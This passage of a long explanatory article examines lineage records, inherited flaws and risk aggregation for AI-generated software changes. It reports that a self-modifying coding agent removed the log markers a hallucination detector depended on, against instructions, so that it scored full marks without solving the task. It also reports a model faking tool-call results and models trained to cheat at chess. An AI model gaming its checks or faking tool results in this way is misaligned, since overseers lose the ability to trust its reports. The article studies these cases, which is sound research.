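| A | 0.50 | 4 | 0.100 | 24% |
| B | 0.40 | 0 | 0.269 | 65% |
| C | 0.20 | 0 | 0.047 | 11% |

Agent A has the highest score, but the system is more likely to pick B because nobody has tried building on it yet.

Next, a language model reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement, written as a request to a software engineer. According to the paper's appendix, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, does this step, although the main text attributes it to the parent. The parent, running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then implements the request in a copy of its own code. A lineage record that lists only the parent would therefore omit the model that proposed the change.

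It would also omit the benchmark's private tests for the failed task, which were part of the material sent to o1 and are therefore ancestors of the new agent. An agent could have used them to store the answers in its code. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and code changes and found no sign of that.

The system then tests the child on 10 coding tasks and, if it can still edit code, on 50 more. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues, the strongest agents attempted another 140. A program accepts any child that runs and can still edit a codebase, even if it does not outperform its parent. About half the agents generated in the SWE-bench run met this requirement.

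The system archives accepted agents with their scores. Zhang and colleagues also kept the code changes and test results behind each agent, so that they could return to an earlier version or study what had happened. The best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0% for the first. Two modifications in its lineage, made in rounds 4 and 56, had lowered the score. A version of the system that kept only the latest working agent reached 23.0%. The archive therefore helped the system improve, as well as giving reviewers a record.

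The archive was useful in another way when an agent gamed its objective. In a separate 150-round run, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop agents from making up tool calls. Given a very long input, Claude sometimes wrote out a command and a successful test result as plain text without running anything. To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code put special markers around real tool calls in the log. If those markers appeared in the model's own text, the model had copied the format of a tool call without making one.

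The agent at node 96 of the tree scored 1.67 out of 2 and made some real progress. The agent at node 114 scored 2.0 after only two modifications, but it had not solved the problem. The change that created it had removed the markers from the log, so the detector had nothing to find. The researchers had told the agent to leave the markers alone and had hidden the detector's code from it.

The lineage record located the exact edit, which replaced three marked log entries with one structured entry under the comment "Use structured format instead of text markers". To someone who didn't know about the detector, this would look like routine tidying. Zhang and colleagues do not report that the lineage record alerted anyone to the problem, and it is hard to see how it could have done so alone. The detector read the agent's log but was not an ancestor of any agent, much as P1 was not an ancestor of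 P2. A record that the detector depended on the markers would have given a reviewer a reason to stop any change that removed them.

In a later system, the family tree can also miss an input. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent revise itself after studying how an agent from another branch handled the same task. The system asks the first agent to identify a useful behaviour and adapt it, without copying the other agent's code, and then attaches the new agent to one parent's branch. If the behaviour later proves harmful, a search of the other agent's descendants would miss the new agent unless the system also logged where the behaviour came from.

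### Bills of materials for software and AI

Organisations are more likely to have an inventory than a full lineage graph. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* defines a software bill of materials (SBOM) as a nested inventory of the elements that make up software. In July 2026, CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* replaced a list the US government published in 2021.

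AI systems have their own guidance. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group released a set of minimum elements for AI, which organisations can add to an ordinary SBOM. The guidance is voluntary, although Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) points to parallel obligations in the EU's AI Act that will become binding. It groups its fields into seven clusters:

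- metadata about the inventory itself
- system-level properties
- models
- dataset properties
- infrastructure
- security properties
- key performance indicators

The metadata and models clusters both have fields that explicitly record derivation. Other fields record what a system contains or how its parts exchange data:

| Field | Cluster | What it records | Type of link |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
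| SBOM dependency relationship | Metadata | That one component includes another, or is largely derived from it | Inclusion and derivation |
| Model description | Models | The earlier model that a developer fine-tuned or distilled, and any known derivatives | Derivation |
| System components | System-level properties | The models, databases and other software in the system | Inclusion |
| System data flow | System-level properties | How data moves between components and to outside services | Running together |

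A recall can require records of both inclusion and derivation. Suppose a developer fine-tunes base model B to make model F, and the clinic installs F. If researchers find a flaw in B, searching the clinic's inventory for B will find nothing unless the entry for F also names B. A lineage graph would link B to F, but it wouldn't list the organisations that had installed F. Investigators need the graph to find the models derived from B and the inventories to find who is running them.

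The field for derivation may not be enough for an automated search. The G7 group puts a model's lineage in a general description, together with its capabilities and limitations. If the developer writes this description in ordinary prose, a program may struggle to trace the lineage through several generations of models.

An SBOM would also usually be too coarse to reveal the clinic's leak. P1, P2 and P3 all change the clinic's own appointment software, which an inventory would probably list as a single component with a new version number after each change. The data flow field could still expose the problem if the clinic described how data moves through individual folders and updated the description whenever it accepted a proposal. An entry that mentioned only a weekly transfer of logs to the support firm would have been correct when the clinic accepted P2 but wrong after P1's first nightly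 run.

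## What later proposals inherit from earlier ones

The clinic's lineage graph shows that P3, the hourly transfer, came from P2, the weekly one, but not which of P2's properties P3 still has. The model that wrote P3 changed the schedule but kept P2's destination, so P3 sends the folder to the same outside firm.

### Inherited, coincidental and new flaws

A descendant inherits a property when an ancestor has it and passes it on, so the descendant would probably lack it if the ancestor had lacked it. Two artifacts can also share a property by coincidence. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (Rong He, 2026) analysed the public logs of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that rewrite their own code. Early in one run, the model that wrote the proposals responded to three different failures in two parent agents with the same idea, which was to let the agent edit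 a range of lines instead of rewriting whole files.

To tell inheritance from coincidence, a researcher can replace the ancestor with a clean version, keep everything else the same, and see whether the flaw still appears. Let k be the chance that a child has the flaw when its parent has it, and c the chance that it has the flaw when its parent is clean. The strength of inheritance is k − c. If a model omits an access check in 30% of its changes whatever code it starts from, k and c are both 30%, so the strength of inheritance is zero, even when a child and its parent both have the flaw.

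If the parent is clean and the child is flawed, the flaw is new. Inherited flaws can also become more severe, more numerous or more widespread in later generations. Few studies measure both k and c, so studies often show that descendants are flawed without showing that the flaws came from an ancestor.

### Repeated revision of the same code

Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, started with ten code samples in C and Java that analysis tools and expert reviewers had found free of vulnerabilities. They asked GPT-4o to improve each sample ten times, using each answer as the input to the next round. They did this with four kinds of request, which produced 400 versions. No human changed the code between rounds.

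The first versions averaged 2.1 vulnerabilities, versions 3 to 7 averaged 4.7, and versions 8 to 10 averaged 6.2. Requests for new features led to 158 distinct vulnerabilities, requests for efficiency to 124, vague requests for "better" code to 67, and even requests for better security to 38.

The starting code was clean, so GPT-4o introduced these flaws during the rounds of revision. In one sequence, it removed a standard protection against malicious database queries in round 2 and began building queries from pieces of text in round 4. It must also have copied many flaws from one round to the next, because the averages imply roughly 1,850 occurrences of a vulnerability across the 400 versions, compared with 387 distinct vulnerabilities. If Shukla and colleagues counted each flaw once per sequence, each appeared in nearly five versions on average.

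The experiment is a worst case, with one older model and no checks between rounds. The abstract reports a 37.6% increase in critical vulnerabilities after five rounds, but the results don't break them down by round, so readers can't check that figure.

A list of ancestors would have been falsely reassuring here, since every version descends from vetted code. Saved versions would be more useful, because an engineer could search them for the round that introduced a flaw. The engineer would test the middle version, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. With ten rounds, this takes at most four tests, provided the flaw stayed once it appeared.

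*SlopCodeBench* (2026), a newer benchmark, measures code quality instead of security. It had 15 coding agents repeatedly extend their own solutions to 36 problems as the requirements changed. Complexity became more concentrated in 77% of the sequences, and redundant code increased in 75.5%. Human-written Python projects also got worse over time, but less often and by smaller margins. Instructions to write good code reduced the initial problems by up to a third but did not slow the decline. These figures do not separate inherited problems from new ones. Doing so would require some agents to start the later tasks from clean code.

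### Errors passed between agents

When several agents work on one task, an error can pass from one to another within minutes. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team. They tested 260 combinations of model, team and benchmark, and reported an "error amplification" factor for each kind of team:

| Organisation | Amplification in the logs | Tasks solved | Failure rate relative to one agent |
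| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent: agents work alone, and an aggregator joins their answers unchecked | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Decentralized: agents debate one another | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Hybrid: a lead agent, plus some direct messages between the others | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |
| Centralized: a lead agent checks the others' work | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |

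The factor of 17.2 is an estimate, from the text in the agents' logs, of the extra work that coordination failures cause. It does not mean that there were 17 times as many wrong answers. The last column follows from the average success rates: independent teams failed 63.0% of tasks and single agents 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18. Kim and colleagues put this second kind of amplification at about 1.1 to 1.3. The log-based factor had no significant effect on performance once they accounted for other features of the teams. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) also criticises Kim and colleagues' model for not separating the size of a task from the way the team is organised.

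The highest factor is also poor evidence of inheritance, because independent agents never see one another's work and so can't copy one another's errors. Their mistakes go straight into the joined answer. The figures for particular kinds of error are more informative. Accumulated rounding and conversion errors affected 20.9–24.1% of single-agent work, 26.4% of hybrid work and 18.3% of centralized work. Passing numbers between agents therefore made these errors more common in one design and less common in another.

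*From Spark to Fire* (2026) gives a cleaner case of copying. The researchers planted a recognisable error in the first agent's instructions and counted how many agents adopted it. In teams arranged in a chain, the error advanced one agent at a time. The other agents were very unlikely to invent the same error, so c was close to zero and nearly all of the spread came from inheritance.

That work also models the effect of repeated exposure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent has a 30% chance of adopting an error from any one neighbour that has it. With two such neighbours, the chance is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51%. A proposal built on several flawed sources is more likely to inherit an error than one built on a single flawed source.

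A record of the messages each agent had read would show the route back to the first agent, but someone would still have to recognise that the statement was false. An independent team has no such route, and a reviewer has to check each agent's work.

### Traits carried by unrelated-looking data

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a model passes on a trait through data that seems unrelated to it. This is harder for a reviewer to see than a copied line of code or a false statement. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They told a "teacher" model to love a particular animal and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only the answers that contained nothing but numbers, then trained a "student" copy of the original model on 10,000 of them. In one version, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4%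 of its answers about animal preferences, up from 8.9% before training.

The effect can be fragile. When Nief and colleagues removed the standing instruction used in its training, the same student mentioned wolves only 12.9% of the time. They also saw the effect only with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the model, and not with full fine-tuning, which changes all of the model's weights. They concluded that it was an artifact of LoRA. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, later produced the effect with full fine-tuning in a small model, so LoRA is not required.

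More worrying traits than a fondness for wolves can pass this way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) made a teacher that cheated at computer chess, for example by overwriting the position of the pieces. They then trained students on the teacher's number lists, using both its final choices and the probabilities it gave to possible next tokens. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with at most 7.3% for control students, whose teachers had no such tendency. The k − c is therefore about 51 percentage points.

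Cloud and colleagues found that an animal preference passed between models built from the same base model, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Their mathematical explanation is that when teacher and student start from the same weights, training the student to imitate any of the teacher's outputs also tends to move the student's other behaviour towards the teacher's. Other results fit this condition. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. Dubiński and colleagues trained one model to count letters, then trained others on its answers to unrelated questions. A student with the same base improved from 27.3% to 44.1%, while a student with a different base scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control.

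Tang and colleagues showed in October 2026 that a shared base is not strictly necessary. They compared each student with the highest-scoring control student:

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
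| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

Even the 14% is well above chance, but the transfer is far weaker than between copies of one model. These experiments used small models and harmless preferences, and some of the strongest transfers between different models came after long training that damaged the students' general language ability. When the students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of its number lists, a preference passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. It is safer to assume that a shared base model makes transfer much stronger but isn't required, although *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), published a month later, still describes it as a condition.

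The students in these studies mostly copied a trait in weakened form. However, *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a related trait sometimes passed more strongly than the teacher's own. A developer who tests a student only for the teacher's trait could miss this.

Lineage records are especially valuable here because a reader can't detect the trait in the data. Records linking the teacher to the dataset and the dataset to the student would show that the student had been exposed. Finding out whether it had acquired the trait would require testing the student.

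### Changes prompted by a failure

Contamination in self-modifying coding agents can also pass to later versions. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) found that it often persists even after the agents evolve further on clean benchmarks.

Ordinary failures might seem easier to remove, because a system like the Darwin Gödel Machine shows a failed task to a model and asks for an improvement. Rong He used the logs to test whether the resulting change fixes that task in particular. The system usually picks the task at random from those the parent failed, so the parent's other failures are a fair comparison. For each child, the measure is

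d = (1 if the child solves the chosen task, otherwise 0) − (the share of the parent's other failures that it solves)

If a child solves the chosen task and 2 of 10 others, d is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. An average d well above zero would mean that changes tend to fix the failures that prompted them.

The average was slightly below zero. Of 145 eligible changes, 12 fixed the chosen task, compared with the 16.4 expected if the choice of task made no difference. The children solved 8.3% of the chosen tasks and 11.6% of the other failures, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of −8.2 to +2.0 points. The test had an 89% chance of detecting an 8-point advantage for the chosen task, so a large effect is unlikely, but a small one remains possible.

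The changes may still have been useful, because the system requests general improvements, and a change that fixed every failure equally would have a d of zero. In a separate experiment with a small Qwen model, feedback about the chosen failure increased repairs of that failure by 20 points compared with feedback about a similar failure. So feedback can direct a change, but there is no sign in these logs that it did.

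Of the 58 tasks tested, a typical change in the main run fixed about 7 and broke about 6. The agents still improved over the run because the system kept the better ones, and their children inherited much of the advantage. If one parent scored 10 points higher than another, its children scored about 6.5 points higher on average. In simulations where changes had no effect on average, selection alone produced a best score of about 51%, close to the actual run's 50%.

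For the clinic, a proposal's stated reason is therefore weak evidence of its effect. If a model writes a change "to fix the failed transfer", the engineer should rerun that transfer and also check the transfers that worked before.

### Does a clean ancestor make a clean descendant?

A reviewer short of time might approve a proposal because it builds on code that has already passed review. That reasoning depends on four premises:

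- The ancestor has no flaw, as opposed to no flaw that anybody has found.
- The descendant has no other source of flaws.
- The step from ancestor to descendant adds no flaw.
- The descendant runs in conditions like those the ancestor's reviewers had in mind.

Tests can miss a flaw in the ancestor. The student with a preference for wolves looked almost normal without its usual instruction, so a developer who tested it only that way might have concluded that it had no flaw. A descendant can also inherit a flaw from a source other than the model it started from. The chess students started from an ordinary model and picked up cheating from the number lists.

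Shukla and colleagues provide the clearest evidence against the premise that a revision adds nothing, since all their flawed versions came from clean code. Human revisions can add flaws too. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (2026) cites a study of 78 security flaws that Mozilla developers introduced while fixing other bugs. An earlier proposal can also change the conditions for a later one, as P1 did when it changed the contents of the folder that P2 sends.

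A clean ancestor is still useful. If P3 copies 200 lines of P2 unchanged and alters one, a thorough review of P2 makes a coding error in the copied lines less likely. P3's reviewer then needs to concentrate on the altered line and on anything that has changed around the code.

The converse is that a clean descendant must have had a clean ancestor. This holds only if every descendant of a flawed ancestor keeps the flawed part, nobody removes the flaw along the way, and the flaw still matters where the descendant runs. A descendant that reuses only P2's schedule would not inherit an error in P2's transfer code.

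Revision can also remove flaws, particularly with outside checks. In *Improving LLM-Assisted Secure Code Generation through Retrieval-Augmented-Generation and Multi-Tool Feedback*, Sriram, Pandita and colleagues (2026) had two models revise their own code using reports from a compiler, a security scanner and a tool that explores a program's possible paths. Vulnerabilities fell by 96% in one model's code, and the rate of critical defects fell from 58.55% to 22.19% in the other's. Shukla and colleagues had asked GPT-4o for improvements without giving it any such reports.

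How well repeated repairs work also depends on the kind of flaw and how much of the project the repair covers. In *The Illusion of Secure LLM Code* (2026), repeated requests consistently fixed unsafe database queries but were less reliable for broader problems, such as flaws in how a program manages user sessions. *Detect--Repair--Verify for LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found the clearest gains when the repair was confined to one file. Repairs across a whole project more often had side effects that later rounds had to deal with.

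A simple model shows how much the ancestor's condition matters over time. Suppose k and c are the same at every step, and each child depends only on its parent. If p_n is the chance that the nth descendant has the flaw, then

p_{n+1} = k × p_n + c × (1 − p_n)

The gap between a line that starts flawed and a line that starts clean is (k − c)^n. Here are the results for k = 90% and c = 5%, which are invented values:

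| Generation | Chance of the flaw after a flawed start | Chance after a clean start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90% | 5% |
| 5 | 63% | 19% |
| 10 | 46% | 27% |
| 30 | 34% | 33% |

The ancestor's condition predicts its children's condition well but becomes a poor predictor after many generations. If nobody ever removes the flaw, k is 100%, so the flawed line stays flawed and the clean line gradually becomes just as likely to be flawed. Real rates also change over time. Shukla and colleagues found that each 10% increase in code complexity went with about 14% more vulnerabilities, so c may rise as the code grows.

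### Finding every descendant of a known flaw

Lineage can't certify that an artifact is clean, but it can tell the clinic where to look once somebody finds a flaw. Suppose an engineer discovers that P2's transfer code also sends files that staff have deleted. By then, P4 has reused the code in a backup job, and P5 has extended that job. A developer has also included P2 in D1, a dataset of the first model's work, and used D1 to train a new model, M2, which wrote P6:

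```
P2 → P3
P2 → P4 → P5
P2 → D1 → M2 → P6
```

The engineer lists P2's children, then their children, and continues until no new names appear. This gives six artifacts to check: P3, P4, P5, D1, M2 and P6. Any of them could have inherited the flaw, and the engineer has to test them to find out which did.

For copied code, the engineer can sometimes stop early. If P4's author rewrote the transfer code and removed the flaw, P5 probably doesn't have it either, unless P5 also took something directly from P2. Training data needs more caution, because deleting P2 from D1 would not change M2, which has already learned from it. If the first model tends to copy more data than it needs, its other work in D1 might also pass on that tendency without any visible sign. The engineer should keep M2 and P6 on the list even if D1 looks clean, and test M2 early if it shares a base model with the first model.

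The search can follow only links that someone recorded at the time. Rong He could compare parents with children only because the Darwin Gödel Machine's logs recorded the links between them. If D1's developer had not recorded that P2 was in the dataset, the clinic's search would have missed D1, M2 and P6.

P1 is not on the list either, because it doesn't descend from P2. To recheck P1 for a similar mistake, the clinic would have to search for the model's name.

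## When risks add up, and how shared causes change the total

The clinic can search by model name to find proposals that might share a mistake. It also needs to combine its risk figures into a total for the whole system. Whether it can add them depends on how it defines risk and, for most measures, on whether the components tend to fail together.

### Expected loss

Expected loss is the average of all possible losses, weighted by their probabilities. If L1 and L2 are the losses from two components, then

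E[L1 + L2] = E[L1] + E[L2]

Expected losses add up however the losses are related. Suppose each of two proposals has a 1% chance of costing the clinic €10,000, so each has an expected loss of €100. If they always fail together, the clinic has a 1% chance of losing €20,000. If they never fail together, it has a 2% chance of losing €10,000. The expected total is €200 in both cases.

The rule requires the system's loss to be the sum of its parts' losses. Suppose each fault has a 1% chance of occurring, either would take the same booking page offline, and the outage costs €10,000 whether one fault occurs or both. The expected loss is then €200 only if the faults never occur together, and €100 if they always do. The sum can also be too low, because a combination can cause harm that neither part causes alone, as P1 and P2 did.

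The separate estimates also have to be up to date, and P2's no longer was once P1 took effect.

### The chance that anything fails

Probabilities of failure don't add in the same way. If the clinic accepts 20 proposals, each with a 1% chance of a serious fault, the chance of at least one fault could be anywhere from 1% to 20%. In general,

max(p_i) ≤ P(at least one fails) ≤ min(1, Σ p_i)

where p_i is the probability that proposal i fails.

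| How the 20 failures are related | Chance that at least one fails | Chance that all fail | Average number of failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| They always occur together | 1% | 1% | 0.2 |
| They are independent | 18.2% | 1 in 10^40 | 0.2 |
| They never occur together | 20% | 0 | 0.2 |

The middle figure is 1 − 0.99^20. The last column is the same in every row because it is an expected value, and expected values add.

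The sum of the individual risks is therefore an upper limit on the chance that at least one of these faults occurs, whether or not the faults are independent. This limit becomes less useful as proposals accumulate. For 200 proposals with a 1% risk each, the sum is 200%, so the upper limit is 100%. If the faults are independent, the actual chance is 86.6%.

### Losses in the worst cases

An organisation may care more about how bad a rare loss could be than about its average loss. Banks have two standard measures for this. The 95% value-at-risk is the smallest amount that the loss stays within at least 95% of the time. The 95% expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst 5% of outcomes.

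A loan has a 4% chance of losing 100 and otherwise loses nothing. Its 95% value-at-risk is 0, because the chance of losing nothing is greater than 95%. Its expected shortfall is 80, the average loss over the worst 5% of outcomes, which consist of the 4% in which it loses 100 and another 1% in which it loses nothing.

With a second, independent loan of the same kind, the chance that neither defaults is 0.96 × 0.96, or 92.16%. That is below 95%, so the value-at-risk of the pair is 100, even though each loan has a value-at-risk of 0. Both loans default 0.16% of the time, so the worst 5% of outcomes contain 0.16% with a loss of 200 and 4.84% with a loss of 100. The expected shortfall of the pair is (0.16 × 200 + 4.84 × 100) / 5 = 103.2, well below 160, the sum of the two loans' separate expected shortfalls.

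| | Expected loss | Chance of any default | 95% value-at-risk | 95% expected shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One loan | 4 | 4% | 0 | 80 |
| Two loans that never default together | 8 | 8% | 100 | 100 |
| Two independent loans | 8 | 7.84% | 100 | 103.2 |
| Two loans that always default together | 8 | 4% | 0 | 160 |

In the last row, where the loans always default together, the lender has a 4% chance of losing 200, yet value-at-risk perversely falls back to 0. Expected shortfall rises to 160, the sum of the separate figures.

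Software faults often resemble these loans, with a small chance of a large loss and no loss otherwise. A clinic that used 95% value-at-risk would assign zero risk to every proposal with less than a 5% chance of failure, and the sum of those values would be zero however many proposals there were.

### Labels and scores

Risk labels such as "low" can't be added together. If a clinic labels a proposal "low" when its expected loss is under €1,000, then 20 "low" proposals could have a combined expected loss of €20 or €19,000. The clinic can add the upper limits to show that the total is under €20,000, but only because it tied the label to a number.

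Many organisations use a risk matrix, in which a risk's label depends on its probability band and its severity band. Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that such a matrix can give the higher label to the smaller risk. Suppose the bands change at a probability of 10% and a loss of €10,000. A 9% chance of losing €9,000, which is an expected loss of €810, falls in the lower band for both and is labelled "low". An 11% chance of losing €100, which is an expected loss of €11, falls in the higher probability band and is labelled "medium".

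Numerical scores can't always be added together. The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) describes CVSS, an open framework that scores the severity of a software vulnerability from 0 to 10. A vulnerability that scores 8 is more severe than one that scores 4, but two that score 4 aren't equivalent to one that scores 8.

Attackers often use several vulnerabilities in sequence. For example, one vulnerability might give full control of a machine but require a user account on it, while another lets a remote attacker do limited damage if a user clicks a link. Under the older CVSS version 3.1 formula, these would typically score 7.8 and 6.3. If the attacker can use the second to get the access that the first requires, CVSS guidance allows the chain to be scored as a single attack, with the second vulnerability's ease of access and the first one's impact. The chain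 then scores 8.8. The clinic could likewise rate P1 and P2 together, as one item with its own label.

### Coherent risk measures

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a measure of financial risk should have. They called a measure with all four "coherent". If ρ(L) is the risk of a loss L, the properties are:

| Property | Formula | Meaning |
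| --- | --- | --- |
| Monotonicity | If L1 ≤ L2 in every outcome, ρ(L1) ≤ ρ(L2) | A loss that is never larger is never riskier |
| Translation invariance | ρ(L + c) = ρ(L) + c | A certain extra cost of c adds exactly c |
| Positive homogeneity | ρ(λL) = λρ(L) for λ ≥ 0 | Doubling every loss doubles the risk |
| Subadditivity | ρ(L1 + L2) ≤ ρ(L1) + ρ(L2) | Joining two losses adds no risk beyond the sum |

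Finance texts usually write these formulas for the value of an investment instead of its loss, which reverses some of the signs. Expected loss and expected shortfall have all four properties, but value-at-risk lacks subadditivity, as the example of the independent loans showed.

A coherent risk measure is subadditive, meaning that the risks of a system's parts add up to at least the risk of the whole. Without this property, a company could lower its reported risk by splitting one system into parts and rating them separately.

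Under standard mathematical conditions, every coherent measure is equivalent to a stress test that takes the highest expected loss across some set of scenarios, each with its own probabilities for the outcomes. Subadditivity holds because the total for two components uses one worst scenario for both, while their separate figures can each use a different one, so the total can't exceed the sum.

It is harder to say whether subadditivity suits a system whose parts interact. On the *Delegation Risk Framework* website, Ozzie Gooen argues that subadditivity "must reflect reality" and that coherent measures need modification if combining AI systems creates extra risk. His page *Compositional Risk Measures* suggests relaxing subadditivity for failures with a shared cause by using convex measures, a looser class. But a shared cause alone doesn't push expected shortfall above the sum of the individual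 shortfalls, as the example of loans that always default together showed.

Changing the loss may be better than changing the measure. Subadditivity applies to L1 + L2, but the clinic's loss is L1 + L2 + L12, where L12 is the cost of the leak that P1 and P2 cause together. A coherent measure still works on this sum, whose risk is at most ρ(L1) + ρ(L2) + ρ(L12). If P1 and P2 would each cost nothing alone and the leak costs €50,000, including L12 raises even the expected loss from zero to €50,000, and all four properties still hold.

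Subadditivity doesn't guarantee that adding the components' figures gives a cautious total, though people tend to assume it does. Reviewers who have only those figures can't treat their sum as cautious until somebody has looked for L12. A similar problem arises in banking, where one bank's failure can spread to another through loans between them. If the estimates for the separate banks leave out those loans, their sum is not a safe limit.

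### The Delegation Risk Framework

On his Delegation Risk Framework website, Gooen tries to apply this kind of accounting to systems made of AI components. He says on its *About This Site* page that he wrote the site over a few days with substantial help from Anthropic's Claude, and that its formulas and numbers are illustrative and not validated.

His main formula is an expected loss:

Delegation Risk = Σ P(harm) × damage

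The sum covers every way a component could cause harm. The Delegation Risk Framework's *5-Minute Introduction* applies it to a bot that answers questions from a company's documents. The part that searches the documents has a risk of $5 a month, the part that writes answers $50, and the part that posts them $1. The total of $56 is within the $500 budget, so Gooen concludes the company can ship the bot.

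The addition is valid however the three components' failures are related, but the conclusion drawn from it is weaker. Suppose the search finds a confidential salary file, the second component summarises it accurately and the third posts the summary to everyone. Each component has done its job, so this harm could be missing from all three lists. The average of $56 also doesn't show how bad a month could get, since it could come from a minor cost every month or a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $560,000.

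A longer example in the Delegation Risk Framework contains an error that matters more. A research assistant has three components with risks of $150, $1,100 and $520, for a total of $1,770. The $1,100 is for a component that deploys code, with $1,000 for buggy code and $100 for malicious code. Gooen adds a verifier that catches 99% of malicious deployments, which reduces the $100 to $1, and gives a new total of $671. But that total omits the $1,000 for buggy code, which the verifier doesn't address. The correct total is $1,671, so the verifier removes about 6% of the risk, rather than the 62% calculated from the printed total.

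Gooen also offers several "inheritance" rules for chains in which one component delegates to another. He gives each link a trust level between 0 and 1. The Delegation Risk Framework's *Risk Inheritance Calculator* applies four rules to a chain with levels of 0.9 and 0.8:

| Rule | Result | When it would be right, if trust is the chance that a link works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multiply the levels | 0.72 | Both links must work, and they fail independently |
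| Take the minimum | 0.80 | Both must work, and the better link fails only when the other does |
| Take the harmonic mean | 0.847 | Never, if both must work |
| "Weakest link" | 0.98 | Either link is enough, and they fail independently |

If one link fails 10% of the time and the other 20%, a chain that needs both succeeds between 70% and 80% of the time. The lower limit applies when the failures never overlap. The harmonic mean gives 84.7%, which is outside this range and higher than the result of either multiplying or taking the minimum, though Gooen presents it as a balance between the two. The "weakest link" rule describes a system with a backup, rather than one that needs both links.

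The Delegation Risk Framework's *Core Concepts* page recommends multiplication as the default and calls it conservative. The product is close to the lower limit here, but for ten links at 0.95 each, the product is about 0.60 and the lower limit is 0.50.

Elsewhere on the site, Gooen multiplies 0.95 by 0.85 and treats the remaining 19% as the share of a component's potential damage that reaches the person at the top. If the two numbers are instead the probabilities that each link holds, 19% is the chance that at least one link fails. If a failure costs $20,000, the owner of the system could still lose the full amount.

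In the Delegation Risk Framework's *FAQ & Common Objections*, Gooen makes a fair case for expressing risk in dollars rather than labels, since a company can then compare a safeguard's price with the loss it prevents. He acknowledges that there is no proof the approach works for AI systems. Where data is lacking, he suggests a failure probability of 0.1 for a language model's output and 0.01 for ordinary code, so a precise total may rest on two guesses. The sum is useful as a first tally of known harms, but the inheritance rules are not ready for decisions about real chains.

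### Common causes and the beta-factor model

A common cause is one fault or condition that makes several components fail together. For example, two proposals may come from the same model, or two automated checks may rely on the same incorrect specification. The Delegation Risk Framework warns that components are rarely independent, partly because they share infrastructure, training data and assumptions.

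Nuclear engineers developed a simple way to include common causes in the 1970s, called the beta-factor model. It splits each component's failure probability p into two parts. A fraction β comes from causes that make all the components fail at once, and the rest comes from causes that affect each one separately. For n components, the chance that all fail is approximately

βp + ((1 − β)p)^n

Suppose the clinic runs two checks on each proposal, each check misses 1% of faults, and a tenth of those misses have a shared cause. The chance that both miss a fault is 0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)², or about 0.108%. If the checks were independent, it would be 0.01%.

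| Number of checks | Faults missed by all, if independent | Faults missed by all, if a tenth of misses are shared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.108% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.1001% |

The second check is still worthwhile because it cuts missed faults by a factor of about nine. The third adds almost nothing because it can't reduce the 0.1% that all the checks miss for the same reason. A different kind of check, with a lower β, would help more than another copy.

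For the 20 proposals with a 1% chance of failure each, a β of 10% lowers the chance that at least one fails from 18.2% to about 16.6%. It raises the chance that all 20 fail from 1 in 10^40 to about 1 in 1,000. Shared causes therefore help slightly when any single failure is unacceptable, but they are a serious problem when the components are meant to back one another up.

This comparison keeps each proposal's failure probability at 1%. In practice, adding a shared component can introduce new faults. If 20 proposals all start using a library with a 2% chance of a serious flaw, each proposal becomes more likely to fail, and the whole system may too.

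Another simplification in the model is that a shared cause makes every component fail, whereas real causes often affect only some. Engineers have more detailed models, but these need a separate estimate for each number of components that could fail together, and few organisations have enough failure data to make those estimates.

Gooen proposes another formula in the Delegation Risk Framework's *Modeling Approaches*, where he redefines Delegation Risk as a probability instead of an expected cost. For a target miss rate t, layers that each stop a fraction e of threats, and a correlation ρ between them, the number of layers required is

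log(t) / log(1 − e(1 − ρ))

With t = 0.001, e = 0.9 and ρ = 0.5, the formula gives 12 layers, but the page gives 7. More seriously, the formula implies that enough layers will reach any target unless the correlation is perfect. But under the beta-factor model, if each layer misses 10% of threats and a tenth of those misses are shared, the layers together will always miss at least 1% of threats, however many there are.

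### Do separately made programs fail together?

Using different programs as backups is an old idea in software engineering. In N-version programming, separate teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system takes a vote among the programs' results. If the teams work apart, one might expect their mistakes to be independent.

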